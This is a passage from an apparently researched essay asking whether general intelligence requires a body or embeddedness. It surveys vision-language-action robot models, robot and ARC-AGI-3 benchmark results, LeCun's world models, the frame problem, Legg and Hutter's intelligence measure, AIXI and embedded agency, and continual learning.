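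Models have also improved at judging when events happen. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a test in which a model must find a particular moment in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee into a cup. The model chose correctly 91.3% of the time, with an average error of just under a second. That is accurate enough for deciding when to begin the next job, but an error of that size could make a nearly full cup overflow.

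### From a camera image to a motor command

The first systems to combine language models with robots used the model only for planning. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes SayCan, which Google released in 2022. Its language model could break the job of cleaning up a spill into steps, such as getting a rag and going to the spill, and knew that a placemat would make a poor rag. The model could not move an arm, so other software had to turn "pick up a rag" into movements, which proved to be the harder part.

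A vision-language-action model (VLA) does both in one network. Google's RT-2, the first model to go by that name, appeared in 2023 and works as follows:

1. The robot's camera takes a picture, and the network converts parts of it into lists of numbers, much as it does with words.
2. The network processes these together with an instruction, such as to move a banana to the number 3.
3. It outputs eight numbers instead of a sentence. Six give the distance and angle the gripper should move, one gives how wide it should open, and one indicates whether the task is finished.
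4. The robot makes the movement, the camera takes another picture, and the cycle starts again.

Each of the seven numbers that describe a movement is a whole number from 0 to 255, because a model that outputs tokens must choose from a fixed list. If the gripper can move up to 10 centimetres in either direction in one step, the range is 20 centimetres and each value covers about 0.8 millimetres. A value near 128 means the gripper should stay where it is.

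Google made RT-2 by taking a model that could already handle text and images and training it further on 130,000 demonstrations. The model was still trained to predict the next token, but the token was now part of a movement that a robot had made under human control. The largest version could produce only one to three commands a second, which is too slow to catch a slipping object. Later models such as Physical Intelligence's π0 output about a second's worth of movements at a time, so the arm can keep moving while the network calculates the next batch.

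Robots trained on enough demonstrations can do some tasks by sight that we would expect to require touch. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of household challenges recalls expecting that inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force. Physical Intelligence trained its robots on more demonstrations, and they did both using only cameras.

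A general language model controls a robot the way it uses other tools, for example by calling a function that moves the gripper to a given point and then looking at the next image. It can also write a program that calls many such functions. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini Robotics-ER, a model with extra training in spatial reasoning, succeeded at controlling robots two to three times as often as the general model Gemini 2.0.

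The main practical difference between a vision-language-action (VLA) model and a general model is speed. A VLA goes directly from the picture to the movement, while a general model may generate reasoning for several seconds first. Berman and colleagues estimate that balancing a legged robot takes about 83 commands a second, and that the language models they tested could produce fewer than one every two seconds. They therefore paused the simulation while the model generated its output, which would be impossible with a robot in the physical world.

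In the same paper, performance depended heavily on the method of control. When language models chose each movement of a simulated robot arm, the best completed 5.5% of a set of kitchen tasks. They did far better when a VLA proposed each movement and the language model could accept, change or replace it. On familiar tasks, however, all of them did worse than the VLA alone, because they overruled good proposals. On three new tasks, the VLA alone never succeeded, but the stronger language models sometimes did. The language models' general knowledge was most useful on tasks that the VLA's demonstrations had not prepared it for.

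### A factory robot, a simulated humanoid and a vacuum cleaner

Google DeepMind now combines the two kinds of model. On November 10, 2026, Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* announced the company's latest VLA. Humanoid robots had tried it on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, where they picked metal brackets from loose piles and placed them in the right containers. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) explains that one model tracked the work while the VLA controlled the arms and hands.

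A 96% success rate on a working production line is impressive but difficult to interpret. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), Google did not disclose the number of trials, their length or the speed of the line. The meaning of the figure also depends on what counts as one attempt. If the 96% refers to single brackets, a robot filling a container with ten of them would get all ten right only about 66% of the time. The trial also covered just one repetitive job. The robot maker Apptronik had given the model a few weeks of extra training for that job, its chief executive told 宋 (2026) in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*.

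Google's laboratory tests covered more than 200 tasks and gave less uniform results. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports, for example, that success rates rose from the previous model's 0% to 93% at closing the lid of a toolbox, from 29% to 75% at taking a mug off a hook, and from 0% to 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. A robot that sweeps successfully half the time would still not be much help at home.

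*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ran a similar test in which general language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised each task five times and could keep only the notes and programs it had written. It then tried the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes across ten tasks, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41.

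Success varied sharply by task. Every model could walk the robot to a goal without disturbing a package, and Astra also never failed at playing a tune on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart. These four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes, so it succeeded in only 21 of the other 60 episodes. All the models together put five dishes in the dishwasher in 90 attempts, and no episode ended with any laundry in the washing machine. The successful tasks involve rigid objects in predictable positions, whereas laundry changes shape whenever the robot touches it.

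A simulation also leaves out much of what makes real robots unreliable, such as worn joints, dirty cameras and materials that do not behave quite as modeled. For comparison, 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports a test that the company XDOF ran on real two-armed robots. XDOF repeated each of 16 tasks 30 times, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of attempts, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts, so soft objects are hard for these models but not beyond them. However, the robots stood at fixed workstations and did not have to move around.

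*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) avoids the difficulty of using hands by putting language models in charge of a robot vacuum cleaner in an office and asking them to help deliver butter. A model had to find the delivered packages, work out which one was likely to contain butter, take it to the person who wanted it, and wait for that person to confirm having taken it. The models decided where to go and what to do, while simpler software drove the wheels.

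The best model scored 40%, compared with an average of 95% for people who controlled the same robot. The people could see and do no more through the robot than the models could, so the controls do not explain the gap. People lost marks mainly because some drove away before the recipient had confirmed the delivery. The models struggled most with planning multi-stage routes and understanding what the people around them expected. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do much better, but the result shows that a system can fail at ordinary physical work that needs no dexterity.

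### LeCun and the house cat

Yann LeCun has argued for years that AI systems that pass law exams understand less about the physical world than a house cat. A cat can look at an unfamiliar shelf, judge whether it can reach it, and jump. No robot comes close to moving through a house as well as a cat. LeCun also points out that a ten-year-old can clear a table and load a dishwasher without practice. The result of five dishes in 90 attempts illustrates his point fairly well.

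LeCun's explanation is that text contains too little information about the world. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the two million nerve fibres from the eyes each carry about one byte a second, the amount of visual data is

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

A large language model of early 2025 might have learned from 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, or 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes. This is nearly all the public text on the internet, and a person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read it. A child receives as much data through the eyes in four years.

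The calculation is rough, and LeCun had earlier assumed ten bytes a second for each fibre, which makes the child's total ten times as large. A more serious problem is that the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much there is to learn from them, because most of what reaches the eyes in one second is nearly the same as in the second before. Children born blind receive no visual data and still acquire language, common sense and an understanding of objects. Their case shows that a child can become intelligent without most of the data in LeCun's calculation, but it does not show that text is enough, because they learn partly by touch.

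LeCun's proposed solution is to train world models on video. He worked on one such model, V-JEPA 2, at Meta before leaving to develop similar systems elsewhere. It learned from more than a million hours of internet video by predicting missing parts. It predicts a simplified description of each missing part rather than every pixel, because details such as the exact movement of each leaf on a tree are unpredictable. The researchers then trained it on less than 62 hours of video from robot arms so that it could also predict the effects of a movement.

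To pick up a cup, the robot receives a picture of the result it should achieve. The program considers many possible movements a and chooses the one that makes

‖P(s, a) − g‖

as small as possible. Here s describes what the camera sees now, g describes the goal picture, and P(s, a) is the model's prediction of what the camera will see after the movement. The robot makes the movement, looks again and plans the next one. In laboratories that had supplied none of the training data, it successfully moved cups in 80% of attempts and boxes in 65%. The researchers had to provide pictures of the intermediate stages too, so the robot did not plan the whole task by itself.

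This shows that a system can learn a good deal about how objects move by watching video. It is less clear that this supports LeCun's view of language models, because many of them now also learn from images and video. A world model trained by watching also learns without a body, apart from those 62 hours. If LeCun is right, intelligence needs a lot of experience of the physical world, and a camera could provide most of it.

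The comparison with a cat also mixes agility with general intelligence. Cats inherit muscles, balance and reflexes that suit jumping, and engineers have not yet built a body as good. GPT-6.2 Astra can read a tune and play it on a toy piano, which no cat can do. Cats lack most of what we mean by general intelligence, so they are a poor standard for it, though a good one for agility and perhaps for understanding a room full of objects.

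### Whether skills carry over from text to bodies

The opposing view is that much of what a model learns from text and images will also help it control a body. The first evidence came from RT-2, a Google robot model trained on web data as well as robot demonstrations. It succeeded in 62% of trials with objects and settings new to the robots, compared with 32% for an earlier model that had not learned from the web. The demonstrations had not taught the robot what the number 3 looks like, but it could still move a banana to a 3 because it had learned to recognise numbers from web data.

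Recent general models provide stronger evidence. Berman and colleagues found that a chat model not trained in robotics could sometimes steer a four-legged robot through a maze or put a plate on a stove. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra briefly led a benchmark that specialised robot models had dominated. Williams describes how an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm with paintbrushes and asked it to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. The model chose the arm's positions itself, and its fifth attempt was remarkably good.

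Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many robot benchmarks. Language models now hold the first two places in its ranking, above every model designed specifically for robots. On five benchmarks Playground has followed since January 2025, the best system now succeeds at least four times in five on 43% of the tasks, up from 25% three months earlier and 17% a year before that. Playground sells robot evaluations and chose how to combine the results, but XDOF's test shows a similar jump.

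The newest results suggest that language is related to some of the hard problems of robotics, such as recognising what an object is for or correcting a plan after a failed attempt. Rodney Brooks, whose robots without internal maps appeared earlier, took the opposite view in an interview quoted in the forum thread *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?*: "Language is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way." His view is more plausible for problems such as reacting quickly or feeling how hard one is gripping something.

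Roboticists disagree about how far the trend will go. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich told Williams that one large model might eventually handle both reasoning and movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubted that Astra would take over robotics, because it is slow, reacts poorly to sudden changes and is too large to run on board a robot. A robot that depended on it would be stranded whenever the internet connection failed. The essay *Robot-Use Agents* describes delays and unreliability as current problems but predicts that engineers will solve them. Much of this disagreement is about computing speed, which has little to do with whether a model understands the physical world.

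Transfer also draws on the experience of people with bodies. The demonstrations that train a VLA come from people who already know how to hold a cup, and the text that trains a language model comes from people who have held cups and spilled them. A model can acquire some of this knowledge without repeating the experience. The robot results therefore count against the claim that each learner needs its own body to learn about the physical world, but they do not show that a system could have learned the same things if nobody had ever had a body.

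China's government is investing heavily in embodied AI, which Premier Li Qiang's annual report to parliament in March 2025 named as an industry for the state to develop. *Embodied AI* (Singer and Zvenyhorodskyi, 2025) describes how provinces then directed money to companies whose systems learn from workers on factory floors. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts China's approach with that of the United States and Europe, where many scientists and the largest companies regard language models as the most promising path to AGI. Zhu Songchun, an influential Chinese advocate of a different path, compares language models to parrots, which repeat what they hear. He would rather build something like the crows that drop nuts on a road for cars to crack, then wait for traffic to stop before collecting them.

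Chinese support for embodied AI is not good evidence that AGI needs a body, because the government has other reasons to want better robots. China's population is ageing, and MERICS's *Embodied AI* notes that the country already has more industrial robots than any other. Its humanoid robots still depend on AI chips and software from the American company Nvidia, so even an embodied AI programme needs a lot of computing power.

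## Embeddedness: being part of the world one acts in

Embeddedness is an agent's close contact with its surroundings. A machine can have this contact without having a body, like the airline reservation system in Brooks's example. Some philosophers think an agent can see what matters in a situation because it is at home there. Mathematicians who study ideal agents mostly treat being inside the world as a source of problems. Jaeger holds that living things inhabit a kind of world that no algorithm can enter.

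### The frame problem and Dreyfus's answer

In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem, a difficulty for programs that reason from explicit statements. When a robot moves a cup, its program needs a statement that the cup is now somewhere else. It also has to conclude that the table has not moved and the door is still shut, which does not follow from a description of the action alone. A program that covers 100 actions and 1,000 facts could need nearly 100,000 statements about what does not change. Logicians have since found compact ways to state that everything stays the same unless an action changes it, but philosophers also use the name for the wider problem of how to tell what is relevant.

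Daniel Dennett illustrated the wider problem in 1984 with a story about three robots. The first has to fetch its spare battery from a room that contains a time bomb. It pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the same wagon. The robot knew this but did not infer that the bomb would come out too. Its designers then build a second robot that checks the consequences of an action before acting. The bomb explodes just after this robot has proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. They teach the third robot to separate relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but its bomb explodes while it is still sitting outside the room, ignoring thousands of consequences it has judged irrelevant.

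The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that more rules would never solve this, because practice changes how a situation looks to a skilled agent. The important features stand out, so the agent doesn't have to search for them among neutral facts. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he gave the example of betting on a horse race. A bettor can usually go by the horse's age, the jockey and past results, but sometimes the decisive fact is that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just had a fight with the owner. Nobody could list all such facts in advance, yet a person who comes across one can see that it matters.

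Dreyfus and his brother Stuart tested this view of skill on Julio Kaplan, an international chess master. Kaplan played at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one a second. The addition left him little attention for calculating variations, but he held his own against a slightly weaker master.

That was an informal test of one player. Better evidence came in 2024, when Google DeepMind researchers trained a neural network to estimate how good each chess move is, then had it play the best-rated move without looking ahead. In fast games against people on the website Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. Dreyfus was therefore right that expert play need not consist of search. But he also thought such skill comes from living in the world with a body like ours, and the network learned it from a fixed set of positions that a conventional chess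 program had evaluated.

Language models pick out what is relevant in a similarly direct way. At each position in a text, the network computes a score s for every token it can use and gives token i the weight

wᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ))

The weights add up to 1, and a score three points higher than another means about 20 times the weight. Training shapes how the network computes the scores. The network does not have to deduce that a token is irrelevant, so it does not get stuck like Dennett's robots. A current model given the facts about the allergic horse and a track overgrown with goldenrod will advise against the bet. However, this mechanism can only weigh what is in the input. It does not solve the problem of knowing where to look, which is where the agent in the vending-machine test went wrong when it failed to check a delivery date.

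### Otto's notebook

Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that parts of the environment can belong to the mind. In their best-known example, Inga wants to visit a museum and remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, wants to go too, and looks up the address in the notebook where he writes what he needs to know. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga. It counts as part of his mind only if he always has it with him, can consult it easily, and trusts what is in it.

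They also cite a study of the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes together. Rotating a shape by 90 degrees on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while rotating it mentally takes about a second. Players therefore rotate shapes on the screen to see whether they fit.

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that something can affect a mind, even continually, without being part of it. This disagreement may not matter for judging intelligence. Otto can do much more with his notebook than without it, and testing him without it would show little about how he manages in daily life. Someone testing a language model that keeps notes in a file must likewise decide whether to include the file in the test.

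### Legg and Hutter's measure

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in many different environments, and expresses this as a formula. The agent and the environment take turns, with the environment sending an observation and a reward and the agent responding with an action.

In one example, somebody repeatedly tosses two coins, and the agent earns a dollar whenever it correctly guesses the number of heads. With fair coins, the best guess is always one, which is right half the time. If each coin came up heads 80% of the time, both would come up heads in 64% of the tosses, and an intelligent agent would notice this and change its guess to two.

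The agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, treated as a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history.
- E is the set of all environments that a program could describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
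- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment on a chosen reference computer.

An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward agents for using Occam's razor, which means preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it does well in one fairly complicated environment and badly in nearly all others.

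*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to measure performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor to give simpler environments more weight. It is unclear why performance in very simple environments should count for so much when the places where we need intelligence, such as hospitals and markets, are complicated. The weights also depend on the reference computer. Legg and Hutter expect the choice to matter little as long as it is reasonable, but a difference of only 10 bits in an environment's description length changes its weight by a factor of 1,024.

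Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) therefore estimates it by testing agents on a large random sample of programs.

Legg and Hutter's formula makes interaction with an environment part of the definition of intelligence, though it does not mention a body. They grant that a system without any goal might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but nobody could observe its intelligence.

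### The ideal agent outside its world

AIXI, an agent Hutter had devised earlier, gets the highest possible score. At each step, it does a calculation that no real computer could carry out. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, giving more weight to simpler ones, then works through all possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

AIXI is a model of perfect intelligence without deep embeddedness. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, who affects the game only by pressing buttons and does not believe that the game is simulating them. The formula likewise keeps π the same from beginning to end, so the environment can give the agent a low reward but cannot damage or rewrite it. AIXI cannot represent that its decisions depend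 on a computer in the environment, so it might drop an anvil on that computer to see what happens.

When an agent is inside the world, the world can alter it. In Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's 2012 model, the agent's program is part of the environment, which determines what program will be there at the next step. The best agent is the program, within a length limit, that would lead to the most valuable future if placed in the world at the start. In the most extreme version, the agent is some of the bits in the computation that makes up the universe. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this seems to cover every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

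An agent inside the world also has to reason about itself. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant discussed the resulting problems in *Embedded Agency* (2019). In one, an agent that knows its own program has to choose between a five-dollar note and a ten-dollar note. Suppose it finds a proof that it will take the five. In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so "if I take the ten, I get nothing" is then true as well. The agent now seems to have a reason to take the five, and doing so makes the proof's conclusion true. The agent's deductions are all valid, so it needs a better way to reason about actions it will not take, rather than more logical competence of the ordinary kind.

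Other agents cause a related difficulty. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI is more powerful than any environment it considers. So if its world contains a second AIXI, the true environment is not among its hypotheses, and the theorems about how well it learns no longer apply.

An agent inside the world is smaller than the world, so it cannot hold a complete model of it. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) treats the agent as a program running on the same computer that simulates its world. However large the agent grows, there is more to learn than it can store, so it has to keep adapting instead of settling on a final solution.

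Wyeth and Hutter tried the most direct fix for AIXI, which is to have it predict its own actions along with everything else. They proved that this can fail even in a world that only repeats each action back, because for some sequences of actions the agent never becomes certain that the next echo will match. An imaginary adversary picks these sequences, and nobody knows whether the agent would ever produce one itself. Rescaling the agent's probabilities to add up to 1 prevents this failure in every world without randomness.

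They are more hopeful about reflective oracles. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult it. Agents with access to one can reason about each other as equals. But the theory still assumes unlimited computing power, which no agent inside a world could have.

All this work treats embeddedness as a difficulty to overcome, not as something that makes an agent intelligent. Every real agent faces this difficulty. For example, a language-model agent runs on a physical computer, and if it has permission to run commands there, the wrong command could delete its notes or stop its own harness. Every machine is embedded in this basic sense, so none fails to be general because it lacks embeddedness.

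### Small worlds and large worlds

Jaeger's argument concerns the kind of world an agent deals with, and it begins with a distinction that the statistician Leonard Savage drew in 1954. In a small world, one can list every possible state of affairs and the result of each action. Savage's example is a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten:

| | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
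|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, and five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelette, and a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, and a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, and one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelette |

A cook who knows how likely the egg is to be rotten, and how good or bad each result would be, can calculate what to do. In a large world, the cook can't list every possible circumstance and action. The gas may be off, a guest may be allergic to eggs, or it may be better to go out for dinner.

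Jaeger argues that organisms live in a large world, while algorithms are confined to small ones. An algorithm's world consists of its code, its data and the computer it runs on. People have put all of this into a definite format, so every problem the algorithm is given has a starting state, a target state and a finite set of computations that might connect them. Turning a vague situation into such a problem requires deciding what is relevant. An algorithm could do this only by solving another well-defined problem, which would require another decision about relevance, and so on forever. Organisms escape this regress because they have to stay alive, so some things matter to them and others don't.

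Parts of this description do not fit current agents. Jaeger writes that nothing in an algorithm's world is hidden from it. But an agent that opens a supplier's website receives information that was in neither its code nor its training data, and whether the supplier is honest remains hidden from it. Although everything the agent receives arrives as tokens from a fixed list, the problems those tokens describe can still be poorly defined, just as people can use the 26 letters of English to ask what makes a marriage happy.

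The regress also has a weak step. Jaeger accepts that bacteria can tell what is relevant, and they do it with evolved mechanisms, without first solving a problem about relevance. Training can produce such mechanisms too. One example is the weights a language model gives to different parts of its input. Jaeger can still reply that nothing matters to the model itself, but that is the earlier argument about having goals of one's own.

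In a practical test in 2025, Anthropic had Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Staff could ask for anything, and nobody had listed the possible requests. After somebody asked for a tungsten cube, Claude found suppliers and began to stock metal cubes, but it sold them at a loss. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online.

Claude could evidently act in a world that nobody had fully defined for it, though it often misjudged what mattered there. Agents have since become much better, but they still do worse on real assignments than on tasks with clear instructions and checkable results. Jaeger is therefore wrong that algorithms cannot deal with large worlds at all, but he is right that they have the most trouble there.

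### How deeply language-model agents are embedded

A language model alone is barely embedded, but tools let it and its environment affect each other repeatedly. For example, an agent can edit a program, read the test results and edit the program again. The agent's environment may also include people who reply to its emails and other agents that change the same files.

The model receives live feedback only when the harness calls it. If a customer cancels an order while the model is generating a long answer, the model cannot take this into account until the next call. An agent also depends on electricity and servers but normally does nothing to secure them. By the definition used here, embeddedness is deep only if the environment also changes the agent, and whether it does depends mainly on what the agent keeps from one step to the next.

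### ARC-AGI-3 and the value of remembering

The best evidence about this comes from ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games in which GPT-6 Astra did so well. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games in which the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move, or select a cell. Nobody tells it what the keys do, what the shapes represent, or what counts as winning. It has to explore, work out the rules, identify the goal, and plan how to reach it. The games use no words, numbers or cultural symbols, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

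The foundation calls the third of these abilities "goal-setting" and links it to autonomy. That is generous, because the model's instructions tell it that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. The model has to work out what counts as winning, but it doesn't choose winning as its goal.

Each level has a score of

S = (h / a)²

up to a limit slightly above 1, where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is the number a fairly good human player took on first meeting the game. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Trying things at random therefore earns almost nothing. Later levels also count for more, so that in a game with five levels the last has five times the weight of the first.

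When the benchmark came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at several levels of reasoning effort, both with the standard harness, which kept only the model's notes, and with the one that also kept its reasoning and compressed the conversation when it grew too long:

| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning also kept |
|---|---|---|
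| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different settings, but the gap is large at every setting. When the harness kept the model's reasoning, the amount of reasoning per move made hardly any difference.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained the likely cause in July, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. After each move, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning. The model still had its past moves and brief notes about them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again every time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old material instead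 of deleting it raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games.

Other companies' models show the same pattern, which matters because OpenAI has an obvious interest in a method that raises its scores. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% with the standard harness and 97.5% with one suited to the model. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and 100%. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard harness, 81.2%, and ARC Prize's *Results* gives 97.7% as its overall figure.

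The standard harness supplies everything needed to solve each game, so the gap shows that GPT-6 Astra's notes left out much of what it had worked out, not that it was unable to infer the rules. People who take the test keep their train of thought from one move to the next, so 99.9% is the fairer figure to compare with their scores. The 62.7% is closer to a measure of how well people could do if a new person made each move with only the previous player's notes. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should succeed under these conditions too. That would be impressive, but it seems strange to require it of a general intelligence when we do not require it of people.

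The second harness also supplied no knowledge of the games. Hand-built harnesses can supply such knowledge, but their benefits do not always carry over to other games. In the foundation's early tests, one such harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another. Keeping a model's own reasoning helps across games because the model fills the record itself. Feedback from the environment is evidently much less useful to an agent that loses the reasoning it used to interpret earlier feedback.

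GPT-6 Astra's notes were still very precise. It invented a compact notation for each game, with entries such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". With a different harness that let it run code, it wrote a program for finding its way through a maze, then others for fighting guards and predicting the movements of patrols. The notation and programs look very much like new ways of representing what it knows, which Jaeger holds an algorithm cannot create.

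However, the games are small worlds in Savage's sense. A grid of that size has 16⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible states, but a short program defines each game completely, and ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and definite endings. Marcus (2026) has argued for years that AI needs symbolic world models. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, he was pleased to see a language model build them, but he expects plenty of problems on open-ended tasks in the real world.

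### Learning that lasts

A model's parameters stay fixed after training, so the model keeps nothing from a finished game unless the harness saves the notes.

Memory files can make up for some of this. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that tests guesses about a game with short series of actions. It saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files that persist between conversations. The agent scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard using one graphics processor for nine hours, without training its parameters on the test games. Faisal adds that Alexis Fox and colleagues won the competition's best-paper prize with a system that keeps a complete history and lets the model search it with code.

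Henry Molaison could not form new memories of events. When the psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to trace a star while watching his hand in a mirror, he improved over three days, although each day he had no memory of having done it before. By contrast, an agent with memory files can look up every earlier attempt, but practice has not changed its underlying skill. Dreyfus thought that beginners follow explicit rules and experts no longer need to. If so, an agent remains a beginner at anything it first met after its training ended, even if it has detailed notes.

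Developers could avoid this by continuing to train the model while it works, which is called continual learning. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. The same parameters help to store many different things, so adjusting them for something new can damage what the model already knew. Jessy Lin and colleagues measured this forgetting in 2025 by teaching a model new facts and then testing it on general-knowledge questions. After ordinary training, its score on those questions fell by 89%. When they changed only the few memory parameters most specific to the new facts, the model learned as much and its score fell by 11%.

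Another 2025 system, SEAL, trains on study notes that it writes itself. After training directly on a passage, the model answered 33.5% of questions about it without seeing the passage again. After learning to write useful notes and training on those, it answered 47%. But it gradually forgot earlier passages as it studied new ones. These experiments show that a language model can keep learning, though neither involved an agent that improved over months of varied work. The most successful ARC-AGI-3 results, by contrast, came from keeping better records.

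In a 2025 essay, the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that a system that learns from human writing mostly learns what people already know, and inherits their mistakes. A model trained on texts from 5,000 years ago might explain physical events by spirits, and reasoning about those texts would not be enough to correct it. It would have to make predictions, act, and see what happened. Silver and Sutton therefore want agents to learn from one continuous stream of experience over years, with rewards that come from the world. A health assistant might learn from its user's heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results.

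Their example of early success is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker. The mathematical results of 2026 strengthen this part of their case, since language models now also learn from attempts that a program can check. But this learning stops when training ends, so it supports the need for experience much more than the need for continual experience. A proof checker is also a very limited environment, whereas the results of a health assistant's advice might take years to appear, and it might still be unclear whether the advice caused them.

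## Whether a system with logic alone can be generally intelligent

A program that can only do logic is not generally intelligent. Prover9, a theorem prover that one of the SemEval teams used, can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but it can't judge whether the premises are true or which ones matter to a problem. Language models can often do both, because they have learned from much of what people have written. The dispute is therefore whether logic and broad knowledge are enough for general intelligence without a body or goals of one's own.

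Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that language models already have general intelligence. *Nature* published the article, a Comment by two philosophers, a linguist and a computer scientist, in February.

### The argument from behaviour

The Comment uses an informal definition, under which a generally intelligent system "can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, drew signed objections to it from several readers. Chen and colleagues accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but they think it is easy to recognise clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which lack it however well they calculate.

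Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We judge that other people are generally intelligent from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.
2. We should judge machines in the same way.
3. Language models do well enough to pass, and on stronger evidence than we ask of any individual person.
4. The things they lack, such as a body and independent goals, are not required for general intelligence.

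Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes three levels of evidence for the third premise. The first is ordinary literacy and conversation. The second is expert performance, such as gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people achieve. Chen and colleagues held that leading models had reached the first two.

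The evidence for the first level includes a 2025 Turing test in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Since they chose the model more often than the real person, the result must depend partly on how human a system seems. The evidence for the second level is better, because seeming human doesn't help a system solve olympiad problems. The Navier–Stokes proof, which came seven months after the Comment, is a good candidate for evidence of the third level.

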